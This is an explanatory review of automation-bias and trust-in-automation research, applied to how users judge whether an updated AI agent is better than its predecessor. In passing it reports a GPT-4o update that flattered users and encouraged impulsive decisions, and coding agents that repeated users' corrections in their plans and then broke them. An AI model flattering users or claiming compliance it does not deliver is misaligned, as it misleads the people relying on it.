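# Automation Bias and Users' Judgements of AI Updates

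## What it means to judge an update, and what automation bias is

Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, largely in simulated flight and control tasks where a machine gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it. The machines in those studies mostly stayed the same, but developers retrain AI systems, and some systems also change in response to users' corrections. After each change, users have to judge whether the new version is better than the old one, which participants in the earlier studies seldom had to do.

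A user might have an AI agent, a language model that can also run commands and edit files, keep her project documents in order. If the agent overwrites notes she needed, she might type "you should have checked the file first". *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent on replies like this. A second model reads the reply and rates the agent's last action several times as good, bad or neutral, and the majority rating becomes a score. If the reply also contains a usable correction, the second model condenses it into a short hint, and training makes the agent more likely to give the answers it would have given if it had seen the hint. This happens in the background while she keeps working.

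Suppose that a week later she gets a message that a new version of the agent, trained on her feedback, is ready. She can keep it or go back to the old one. She tries it on three documents, and each time the agent opens the file before changing it. These results suggest that the update worked, but the new version could still be worse than the old one.

### What an update changes, and how it can fail

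A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do in each situation. A modern agent's policy comes from the numerical weights of a neural network and any instructions and memories the agent reads before it acts, rather than from a rule that someone wrote out in full. An update replaces an old policy with a new one. Fine-tuning does this by training an existing model further. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes ChatGPT by first training the model on ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Other updates change only what the agent keeps in memory.

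*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) lists misspecified rewards, limited data and conflicting preferences among the reasons an update from human feedback can leave a policy unchanged or make it worse. A misspecified reward scores something other than what the user wants. OpenAI's post-mortem describes one such case. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that they, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The new version validated people's doubts and encouraged their impulsive decisions. The small group of users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of its release.

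Too little data produces a different failure, in which the update learns the right lesson but applies it too widely. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) tested methods in which an agent practises on training tasks and rewrites its own instructions after each failure. In one run, an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one became an instruction to always create one. Of 21 final sets of instructions that improved results on the training tasks, only 5 kept the whole improvement on new tasks. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the evidence for each change, which comes from a few recent episodes, and the change itself, which persists in everything the agent does later. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons drawn from single episodes often helped on tasks of the same kind but did harm on tasks that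 were only superficially similar. A user who re-tests only the case she complained about will not see that harm.

Preferences conflict when several people train one agent, or when one person wants different things on different days. For example, one member of a team may want temporary files deleted while a colleague needs them to trace a fault. Whatever the agent learns to do with the files, it will become worse for one of the two people.

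An update can also change very little. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that people had given to coding agents and tested whether six models followed the same kinds of preference in later tasks. With no record of past corrections, the agents satisfied 31.6% of the applicable preferences. With Mem0, a tool that stores past corrections and retrieves the relevant ones, they satisfied 42.5%, so they still violated more than half. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, and then broke it. An agent's repetition of a correction is therefore rather weak evidence that the agent will follow it.

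Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that additional training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, and that the most recent version is not necessarily more correct than earlier ones.

### The judgement, stated exactly

Solomon and colleagues, who had people correct an agent in a simple grid game and then compare its old and new policies, give the question a precise form. Let $\pi$ be a policy, and let $R^H(s,a)$ be the reward that reflects how much the user (H for human) likes action $a$ in situation $s$. The value of the policy to that user is

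$$V^H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl(R^H(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,R^H(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R^H(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\bigr)$$

This is the total reward she can expect if the agent follows $\pi$ from step to step, with a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The update helped if

$$V^H(\pi_{\text{new}}) > V^H(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

The inequality is strict, so an update that changes nothing has not helped. The reward is the user's own, which may differ from the score used to train the agent. The value is an average, which in practice must be taken over all the situations in which she will use the agent, weighted by how often each comes up.

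Whether an update helps a user overall depends partly on how often she does each kind of task. In an invented example, a fifth of her tasks involve existing files, and the new version is 5 points better for her on these than the old one. On the other four-fifths, the agent now searches for files that do not exist, which makes it 2 points worse. The average change is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so the update failed even though the agent learned what she taught it. If half of her tasks involved existing files, the average change would be +1.5. Engineers call a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong a regression. An update with many regressions can still help overall, and one that fixes every fault the user complained about can do harm overall.

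### Automation bias and the terms around it

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with computer-aided flight and control tasks, Skitka separates two errors that automation bias can produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows automated advice that other available information shows to be wrong. Users could plausibly make similar errors when the automated cue is an update notice. A user who overlooks a regression because it was not in the release notes makes something like an omission error. A user who keeps the new version because the notice called it improved, despite clearly visible task failures, makes something like a commission error.

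Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, because someone who has stopped checking has little besides the automated cue to rely on.

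*Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour: using the system or accepting what it produces. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because people also act under time pressure or find that engaging the automation takes more effort than it saves. A user may therefore keep a new version she distrusts because going back is a nuisance, so a click on "keep" is imperfect evidence of what she believes.

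Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is particularly relevant to updates because, when it is poor, a large change in the system produces only a small change in trust. A user whose trust was well calibrated to the old version could then trust a much worse successor about as much.

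The word "feedback" also has two meanings here. Corrective feedback is what the user tells the system in order to change it, such as the complaint about the overwritten file. Outcome feedback is what the user learns about whether the system's output was right, such as a colleague's report that the notes are intact. The user in the example has given plenty of corrective feedback but may have received hardly any outcome feedback about the new version. Users can easily mistake the work of correcting an agent for knowledge of how it now behaves.

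### Scoring the judgement

An update helped or it did not, and the user judges that it helped or that it did not. This gives four possible results.

| | User judges that it helped | User judges that it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Update helped** | Hit | Miss: the user turns down a real improvement |
| **Update made the system worse or left it unchanged** | False alarm, here called **false acceptance** | Correct rejection |

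Automation bias is one cause of false acceptance, the error of interest, but not the only one. A user who ignores the notice and tests the agent conscientiously can still make this error by happening to pick tasks on which the new version does well.

Counting errors is a poor way to compare people, because the count mixes how well they can tell good updates from bad ones with how ready they are to say "it improved". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each update leaves the user with an impression of some strength, that updates which helped leave stronger impressions on average, and that the user says "improved" whenever the impression passes a threshold, the criterion. The hit rate is the share of helpful updates that she accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of unhelpful ones that she accepts. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations from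 the middle of a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -0.5\,\bigl(z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\bigr)$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two sets of impressions; at zero the user cannot tell the updates apart at all. The criterion $c$ measures response bias. It is zero when she favours neither answer and negative when she leans towards "improved". (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

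Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 updates, of which 60 helped and 40 did not. Ana accepts 54 of the helpful updates and 28 of the others, so her hit rate is 0.90 and her false alarm rate is 0.70. That gives $d' = 1.28 - 0.52 = 0.76$ and $c = -0.90$. Ben accepts 39 and 14, for rates of 0.65 and 0.35, which gives $d' = 0.77$ and $c = 0$. Ana is right 66 times and Ben 65, not far above the 60 that someone would get right by accepting every update unseen. Ana and Ben are about equally good at telling helpful updates from unhelpful ones, but Ana accepts twice as many unhelpful updates, while Ben rejects 21 helpful ones to her 6. Whether Ana's tendency to accept is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Her policy may be better than Ben's if a bad update only wastes an afternoon, but not if it deletes files.

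$d'$ is independent of response bias only if both sets of impressions are normally distributed with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. It looks doubtful for updates, since those that did not help include some that changed nothing and some that did serious damage. Researchers can test the assumption with graded confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers. The formulas also fail when a person accepts every helpful update, because $z(1)$ is infinite. The most common fix is to replace a rate of 1 with $(n - 0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of updates used to calculate that rate.

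When people see two versions side by side and must choose the better one, the share of correct answers measures their sensitivity directly, provided they favour neither version beforehand. If the screen labels one version "new", people who expect new versions to be better do not meet this condition, so their choices can still reflect response bias.

### From one output to two policies

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check an AI system's outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. These people judge one output at a time, as the operators in the older experiments did. Skitka's participants saw an automated aid recommend an action, and they also had gauges that they knew were always accurate. The aid could be wrong, but participants could see this by checking the gauges, and the aid worked the same way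 throughout the trials.

The user with the new agent has no such gauge. She has to judge which of two policies is better on average, over tasks most of which she has not yet set, and she has watched each policy on only a few cases, probably different ones. What she knows about the old version may no longer apply. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two equivalent patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot tell from the outputs which version to believe. An operator who made a commission error had usually failed to use available information, but a user can check everything available and still accept a worse policy, because the tasks on which it is worse have not come up.

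## How operators come to accept wrong automated advice

Operators in the older experiments usually had the readings they needed to catch a wrong recommendation, but many followed it anyway. Typically, an automated cue arrives, such as a message that a valve in the oxygen supply has stuck open, while the operator is busy with other work, so she gives it only part of her attention. She skips the readings that would confirm or contradict the message, or she looks at them and follows it anyway. She then acts, and if nothing visibly goes wrong, she has no reason to suspect an error. When the aid overlooks a fault, no message appears, so she assumes all is well and doesn't check the readings.

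Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trace the idea of automation bias to a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka, *Human decision makers and automated decision aids*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, wrote that people could make commission errors either because they never look for other information or because they have it and discount it. Telling people to check helps prevent only the first kind of error.

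### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss readings when they have no automation, so omission errors might just be ordinary lapses of vigilance. To test this, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. Skitka's NASA report describes at length what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds unless they responded. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers told both groups that their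 instruments were 100% reliable and warned the aided group that the aid was not.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly and failed to announce six. On the other six, it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
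| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events on the same displays. Ordinary lapses cannot account for that gap. (The discussion in the NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which makes their accuracy 59%.) Commission errors were even more common. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nine followed all six, and only one followed none.

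In the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, because it helped them on the 88 where it did not fail. The abstract presents the students without the aid as the better performers, which was true only for the 12 events where the aid failed.

The students who used the aid relied on it even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its recommendations by nearly as much. This is the reverse of overtrust as usually defined, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain their errors. A user with a modest opinion of an AI system may still fail to check its work.

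Skitka also correlated the errors with the students' answers to a questionnaire. Those who made more commission errors agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints (a correlation of 0.66) and that it made them more accurate (0.59). Those who estimated that the aid had given more wrong recommendations made fewer commission errors (−0.44). The report's text reverses this last result, as if the students with the most faith in the aid had made the fewest errors. The correlation also doesn't show that doubting the aid prevents errors, because the students answered after the flights, and those who had caught the aid in several errors would remember more of them.

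### Competing tasks

Skitka gave all her students several tasks at once, so her experiment cannot show whether divided attention mattered. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected was constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

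After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. They were therefore able to see the failures, but missed them when they had to divide their attention between monitoring, tracking and fuel management. High reliability alone is unlikely to explain the missed failures, because the constant condition included automation that performed poorly throughout.

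Simple learning may be enough to produce complacency, although the word suggests an attitude such as smugness. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of an operator, based on neural network principles. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator. These results can therefore be explained without assuming smugness, though the model's fit does not prove that people learn in the same way.

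*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, uses one model to explain why complacency and automation bias overlap. Researchers had mostly treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both depend largely on where people direct their attention. Complacency is more likely when manual tasks compete for a person's attention, and automation bias is more likely when an imperfect aid's advice can replace a person's own search for information. Both also depend on the person, the situation and the automation together, including how readily someone trusts machines, how busy they are and how consistently the system performs.

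Manzey and colleagues describe a loop that should lead operators to check an automated aid less and less. When the aid gives correct advice, the operator's trust rises and she puts less effort into checking. As long as the aid keeps working, she saves effort without any harm, which encourages her to check even less. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected a single failure to have a stronger effect than a single success.

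The loop depends on the failures an operator sees, which may be fewer than those that occur. If she follows wrong advice and notices no harm, the episode feels to her like another success.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

Some researchers object to the word complacency because an operator who checks a reliable machine only occasionally may be using her time well. Suppose that advice is wrong with probability $p$, that a check catches wrong advice with probability $q$, and that catching it avoids a loss $L$. A check that costs $k$ is worth making if

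$$p\,q\,L > k$$

Suppose an aid is wrong 2% of the time, a check catches 90% of its errors, and an uncaught error takes five minutes (300 seconds) to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 = 5.4 seconds. If checking takes eight seconds, a sensible operator skips it and occasionally follows bad advice. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, the average saving rises to 16.2 seconds, so the operator should check.

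An operator who misses an automation failure is not necessarily complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint from 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". To show that an operator checked too little, a researcher has to say how much checking would have been right. The standard cannot be constant watching, because people cannot sustain perfect attention, as Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*.

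*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out one standard for judging complacency. It models a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates how efficient each way of dividing attention among them is. In this model, the most efficient way does not depend on how reliable the automation is. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

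This result counts against the idea that complacency explains the poor monitoring. It also weakens the usual excuse for monitoring less, because good automation did not justify doing so in this task. Any such conclusion depends on how heavily the modeller weights missed failures and neglected tasks.

Skitka's figures give the objection some support. A student who always obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have answered 88 events correctly, four more than the average student without an aid. But the gauges were always right, so a student who also checked them could have done better still. The experiment did not detect any benefit to the aided students from skipping checks. Their tracking was not significantly better than that of the unaided students, and they reported just as much difficulty and effort.

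The calculation usually comes out differently for an update, because a single decision affects many tasks. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of adding a minute to each of a user's next 300 tasks, and a trial would reveal the problem only half the time. The trial's expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 minutes, so it is worth running if it takes less time than that. The saving is smaller if she would notice the problem within a few days anyway and could easily go back to the old version. Even so, an operator's good reasons for accepting a single recommendation without checking it do not carry over to a user accepting an update.

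### Checking and still following the advice

Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people discount readings that contradict an aid. In one of them, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. After a bang and a smell of smoke, the computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The students chose between following the computer and following the gauges 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for each and an airport either near or far. Skitka scored each choice +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges.

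The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither source. When one source was more reliable, most followed it. In a similar scenario about a car with an engine warning, the average among 69 other students was −0.01. Skitka concluded that people who commit commission errors have probably failed to look at the other information, since they weigh it sensibly when they see it.

Averages near zero hide some variation. In the aircraft scenario, choices clustered around two points, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges. The scenarios also showed participants both sources, with percentages, and gave them no other tasks. To learn what people do in a busier setting, researchers need a record of what they looked at.

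Manzey and colleagues obtained such a record with a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When an alarm signalled a failure, the operator had to identify the fault and order the right repair. She also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a communications icon. Each reading was hidden until she clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the log shows which readings she opened and how long she spent on them. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings were necessary to verify each diagnosis, which gave them the kind of standard needed to address the objection about complacency.

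In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for hours and passed a test on the system. Fourteen then worked without help, and 42 had an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering repairs. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 working without the aid identified the same fault correctly.

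Only seven of those 18 students had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, but those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. They seem to have opened the readings without taking them in.

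The second experiment was designed to test that explanation. This time 88 students used the aid, and the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had looked at and what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
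| Had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all, could report the contradiction, and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

The one student who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for his decision. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call the middle group's error "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of those four students reported a normal nitrogen flow, which they would have seen if the aid had been right, but the actual flow was much lower. They may have looked without paying attention, as the researchers believe, or the diagnosis may have influenced how they read or remembered the number. Four people are too few to decide between these explanations. Either way, a record that someone opened the evidence is poor proof that she used it. Similarly,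 a user who has read that a new version is improved may open the documents it edited but only skim them.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not consult readily available evidence against the automated cue, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the cue anyway. It likens the weak form to complacency and associates it with negligence. Six of the 11 students showed the weak form and one showed the strong form. The other four fit neither description, because they consulted the evidence but still did not know what it showed. "Negligence" also seems too harsh a term for a student who opened every required reading.

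Discounting in the strict sense therefore looks rare, at least among trained people with unambiguous readings. Evidence about an AI update is seldom so clear. A task may fail because of bad luck or an unclear instruction, which gives a user plausible reasons to disregard the failure. The low rate of discounting in the capsule may therefore not hold for users judging updates.

The first experiment also tested whether users make more errors when the aid does more of the work. One version only diagnosed the fault, another added a list of actions, and a third carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. In these groups, 43%, 50% and 36% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, but with 14 students per group the differences were not significant. However, Manzey and colleagues cite Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), who found that wrong advice in a command-and-control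 task harmed performance most when the aid recommended a specific decision.

The version that carried out repairs did reduce one kind of checking. Verifying the most complicated faults required students to intervene in the system as well as read values, and students with this most automated aid tended to skip the interventions. They also accepted its diagnoses faster. A user whose agent does all the work might likewise read its summary but never run the program it changed, though a study of a simulated capsule is not direct evidence of this.

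### Whether a run without failures lowers checking

According to the loop, people should check less and make more mistakes the longer an aid works without a visible failure. The second capsule experiment tested this. Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and the other half saw twenty. Within each half, some students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

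| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Six of 44 students erred after five correct diagnoses and five of 44 after twenty, which is not a significant difference. Among students given the longer run, those who had seen no early failure opened an average of 92.0% of the necessary readings, compared with 97.4% for those who had. Neither figure changed significantly over the two hours. Stated trust rose over a run of correct diagnoses, which is the first half of the loop, but the expected decline in checking did not appear.

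Seeing the aid fail early had a larger effect. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. With only 11 errors in the experiment, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction agrees with earlier work. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same kind of task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In those studies too, people who had never experienced a failure checked the diagnoses less.

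In the first experiment, students checked less over time, but they dropped only useful readings that weren't necessary. They kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. This looks more like learning an efficient routine than growing careless. Such a routine is safe when someone has established which readings are enough to settle the question. Nobody has a complete list of the tests needed for a new version of an AI agent, so a user who runs only the tests that seem essential may skip the one that would have exposed a regression.

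Detection suffered within about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiments, while checking held up for two hours in the capsule, possibly because of the alarm. In the capsule, each fault came with an alarm and a diagnosis to verify, so the system prompted every check. In the 1993 simulation, participants had to keep watching for malfunctions that the automation had missed, with nothing to tell them when to look. An update notice may likewise prompt one round of checking on the day it arrives. But a regression that surfaces three weeks later comes with no prompt, so the 1993 result is probably the better guide to whether a busy user will notice it. Manzey and colleagues caution that laboratory studies compress into hours what develops over months or years at work.

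### Evidence from AI advice

More recent studies replace the simulated cockpit with AI recommendations about patients, job applicants or investments. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, examined 35 peer-reviewed experiments from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven dealt with healthcare. Many of the researchers found that wrong recommendations led people to make errors, including some people who said they thought little of the AI's advice.

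Several studies in the review fit the attentional account. Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity and found that the workload of difficult decisions contributed to overreliance. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's suggestion influenced people's answers more when they had less time to decide after seeing it. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing among job applicants decided more accurately when they reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists heatmaps that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to produce overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest of the image.

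In the 1993 experiments, the problem disappeared when monitoring was the only task, but Romeo and Conti's review cites an earlier one by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in single tasks as well. Lyell and Coiera linked the bias to the difficulty of verifying what the automation has done. This is consistent with the capsule data, where students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a fault was simple to verify and completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when it was complicated. Comparing two versions of an AI agent is harder than verifying either kind of fault, so a user with no other task could still cut the comparison short.

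Some studies found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to make employment decisions about teachers and found that they followed an algorithm's advice selectively, when it agreed with their stereotypes about an ethnic minority. Selten and colleagues (2023) and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also found no automation bias. Romeo and Conti read all three studies as evidence that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with existing beliefs, can influence people more than automation bias does. Sato and colleagues (2020) found that people under high load still monitored an unreliable warning system effectively.

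The evidence from AI advice is also less precise than the figures from the capsule. The most common measure in the 35 studies was agreement with a wrong recommendation. A person may agree because she did not check, because she checked without taking anything in, or because she would have made the same mistake alone. A comparison group without AI can rule out the third explanation, but separating the first two requires a record of what people looked at and what they took from it. The review's search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which may have favoured studies that set out to find such errors over studies of people relying on AI sensibly.

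Together, the studies support the claim that load and skipped verification make wrong AI advice harder to catch, but they give much weaker support to the idea that people defer to a machine whatever it recommends. Skipped verification and confirmation bias lead to different predictions about how users judge updates. A user who has stopped checking will accept a bad update whether or not she expected it to help, while a user with a confirmation bias will accept a notice that her corrections have improved the agent but may closely examine a notice that they have made it worse.

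## How trust follows reliability, and what that predicts about updates

People who trust a machine tend to check it less, so knowing what makes trust rise and fall helps predict how they will treat an update. Much of the early evidence comes from simulated pasteurisation plants, in which psychologists introduced faults and recorded how operators' trust changed. As with an updated AI system, the machine's performance could change while people were using it, but the changes came from faults and repairs rather than new versions.

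### Two simulated plants

Muir and Moray (1996) ran experiments in which an operator controlled a milk pasteurisation plant, pumping raw milk from a vat through a heater. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and describes the task in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The operator tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible, setting the heating by hand but with the option of leaving the pump to an automatic controller. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85°C counted as pasteurised. Colder milk returned to the vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted.

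Some pumps delivered the flow the operator requested, some delivered 10% more, and some varied randomly around the requested flow. The display of the pump's rate could be accurate or have one of the same two kinds of error. Operators ran each of the nine combinations four times and rated their trust after every run.

Muir and Moray found that operators used the automatic pump when they trusted it, took over when they distrusted it, and monitored it less as their trust rose. According to Lee and See, a system's worst behaviour had a disproportionate effect on trust, and a small unpredictable fault could reduce trust more than a large constant one. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by asking for less, but she can't do this when the error varies.

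Jieun Lee's replication weakly supports the link between trust and use. Twelve students took part, but the analysis left out three who had let the vat run empty. Trust correlated with time in automatic mode at 0.31, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation is uncertain because all 324 ratings came from nine people. Trust was lower with a randomly varying display than with an accurate one (75 against 83 out of 100), but errors in the pump itself had no significant overall effect on trust.

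FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the published version of this replication as failed. The results differ mainly in what best predicted trust at each stage. Muir and Moray found that faith in the machine's future behaviour was the best predictor at first, then its dependability, and later its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout.

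### The trust equation

John Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment used a similar plant that made orange juice. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that each participant ran it 60 times over three days and rated trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. The faults were discrepancies between the setting an operator chose and what the system delivered. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings. With the products multiplied out, it is

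$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1}$$

Here $T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, and $P_t$ is performance as a percentage of the best possible. $F_t$ is 0 if there is no fault and otherwise ranges from 1 (an average discrepancy of 15%) to 4 (35%). Just over half of the previous trial's trust carries over. The term for the previous fault is positive because it cancels part of the drop that past trust carries forward.

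If performance stays at 80% and there are no faults, trust settles at 9.1. The table shows what the equation gives if a fault of size 3 occurs on one trial only, and if it begins on that trial and persists. Performance stays at 80% in both cases to isolate the effect of the fault.

| Trial | Fault on trial 1 only | Fault from trial 1 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
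| 2 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 6.0 |

The operator's trust after the first trial is the same in both columns because she cannot yet know whether the fault will last. Lee and See call lasting faults chronic and give a software bug as an example. A regression in an AI system is also a chronic fault. In the experiments, trust fell under chronic faults until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. The fault terms alone cannot reproduce this recovery.

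Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding data from two or more trials back did not improve the fit. Older events therefore matter only through their effect on existing trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that it may not apply outside this experiment. Its coefficients cannot be used to predict how many days a user needs to notice that her AI agent has got worse. The model also assumes that she can see how well each trial went.

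### Trust against self-confidence

In John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), operators generally used automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and otherwise worked by hand. Trust alone did not predict when they would use it. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The model also described operators' behaviour in a further experiment with different faults.

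Both sides of that comparison can be inaccurate. Lee and See cite a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another study, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way.

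People also take time to act on the comparison. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee (2006) in which the preference for automation moves a fraction $s$ of the way towards its current advantage at each step:

$$\text{preference}_n = (1-s)\,\text{preference}_{n-1} + s\,d + \text{noise}$$

where $d$ is the average advantage of automation over manual control. If $s$ is 0.2 and the advantage changes from +2 to −2, the preference goes from 2 to 1.2, 0.56, 0.05 and then −0.36, ignoring the noise. The operator switches to manual control only at the fourth step.

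Choosing between two versions of an AI system is different from choosing between the system and doing the work by hand. Suppose a user would rate the old version 8 for work on spreadsheets, the new one 6 and herself 4. If the new version has replaced the old one, she will keep using it because it is still better than working by hand. Her continued use does not show whether the update helped. A developer who counts it as approval would record a false acceptance, even though the user never accepted the new version over the old one.

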